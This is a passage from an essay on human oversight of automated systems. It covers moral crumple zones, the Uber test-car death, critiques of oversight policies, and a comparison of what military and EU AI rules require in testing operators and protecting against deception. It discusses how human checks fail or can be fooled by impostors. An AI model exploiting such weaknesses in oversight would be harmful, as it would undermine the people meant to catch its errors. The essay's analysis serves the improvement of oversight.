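| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws or workplace demands | Superiors in Gaza shouted for more targets |

They say the list is not exhaustive, and it has no separate entry for someone who tries to deceive the person in the loop.

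They want the law to favour involved interactions, because each question reveals something about the machine's work and gives the person a chance to influence it. That is plausible for a loan or a medical diagnosis, but a simple veto is enough to stop a harmful action if the person has independent evidence. A reviewer with a recent photograph and a veto could have saved the school in Minab, while asking 20 questions based on the old database probably would not have.

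### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had limited control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their panel had suggested that a valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

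In a more recent example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if the automated driving failed. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified her for 4.1 seconds, and warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

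A driver who watches a phone on a public road deserves some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job in which a person had to stay alert with nothing to do, and its software warned the driver too late to help. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Chiodo and colleagues complain that the law did not hold the company accountable in any way. That goes slightly too far, since Uber reached a private settlement with the victim's family.

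Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, extends the criticism to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and argued that the oversight does not work because people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies still make flawed algorithms look safe, which helps agencies to adopt them and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the operator. On this view, a weak requirement can be worse than none, because without it an agency might have had to fix the algorithm or abandon it.

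Defenders of human oversight can reply that a named, accountable person behaves differently from an anonymous one, and some evidence supports this. In *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, penalties in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment slowed people down without making them much more accurate, which suggests that accountability helps only those who have something useful to check.

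A named person also gives the injured party someone to question. Someone refused a loan can ask the official for reasons and appeal to a superior, and a court can order the official to testify. In some cases where the GDPR allows fully automated decisions, it gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Being able to appeal is valuable even if the official catches few mistakes, because an appeal can correct one that the first review missed, but it is worth much less to the victims of an airstrike.

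The crumple zone is a reason to hold the organisation responsible too, rather than to excuse the operator in every case. Chiodo and colleagues note that blame is easiest to assign when a person makes one yes-or-no decision about an opaque output, while a long exchange between person and machine is easier to explain but makes blame harder to divide. They suggest that courts could learn from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure by several employers. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, without proof of whose fibres had caused the illness. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full compensation from one employer. Parliament's version would be better for someone harmed by an automated system, since they could claim in full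 from the company and leave it to pursue the others.

### What the rules make anyone measure

None of these rules requires a measured catch rate, and their protections against deception mostly concern the machine:

| Rule | Required for the human | Required testing or records | Protection against deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | A design that allows appropriate judgment, and training | Realistic tests of the weapon | The weapon must resist tampering, and its AI must resist spoofing |
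| Lima statement | Control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | The system's declared accuracy | The system must resist manipulation |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Separate verification by two people | A log of who verified the match | None specific to the verifiers |

The Department of Defense makes an official responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but these cover only how well the autonomous functions perform. The directive does not require testers to count how often operators approve a wrong target, though they could do so in the same realistic trials.

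Resistance to spoofing means, for example, that a decoy should not fool a weapon's sensors. It does not protect against an impostor who persuades the weapon's operator by radio that a school is a barracks. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but the criminals who robbed Arup would have been unlikely to comply. The Act's high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, which are the ones an impostor would most want to defeat.

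Green's alternative comes closest to requiring agencies to measure how well human oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that its use was appropriate and support any proposed human oversight with evidence that people can do the job. An agency that had never tested its reviewers could not provide that evidence. The public would then have a chance to review the agency's justification.

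Airport security shows that such testing is practical. EU aviation rules provide for software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, so that an airport can record how many each screener finds. The same method would work for payment requests and military targets. The tests would have to change often, because screeners who learn to recognise the test images may still miss a real weapon that looks different.
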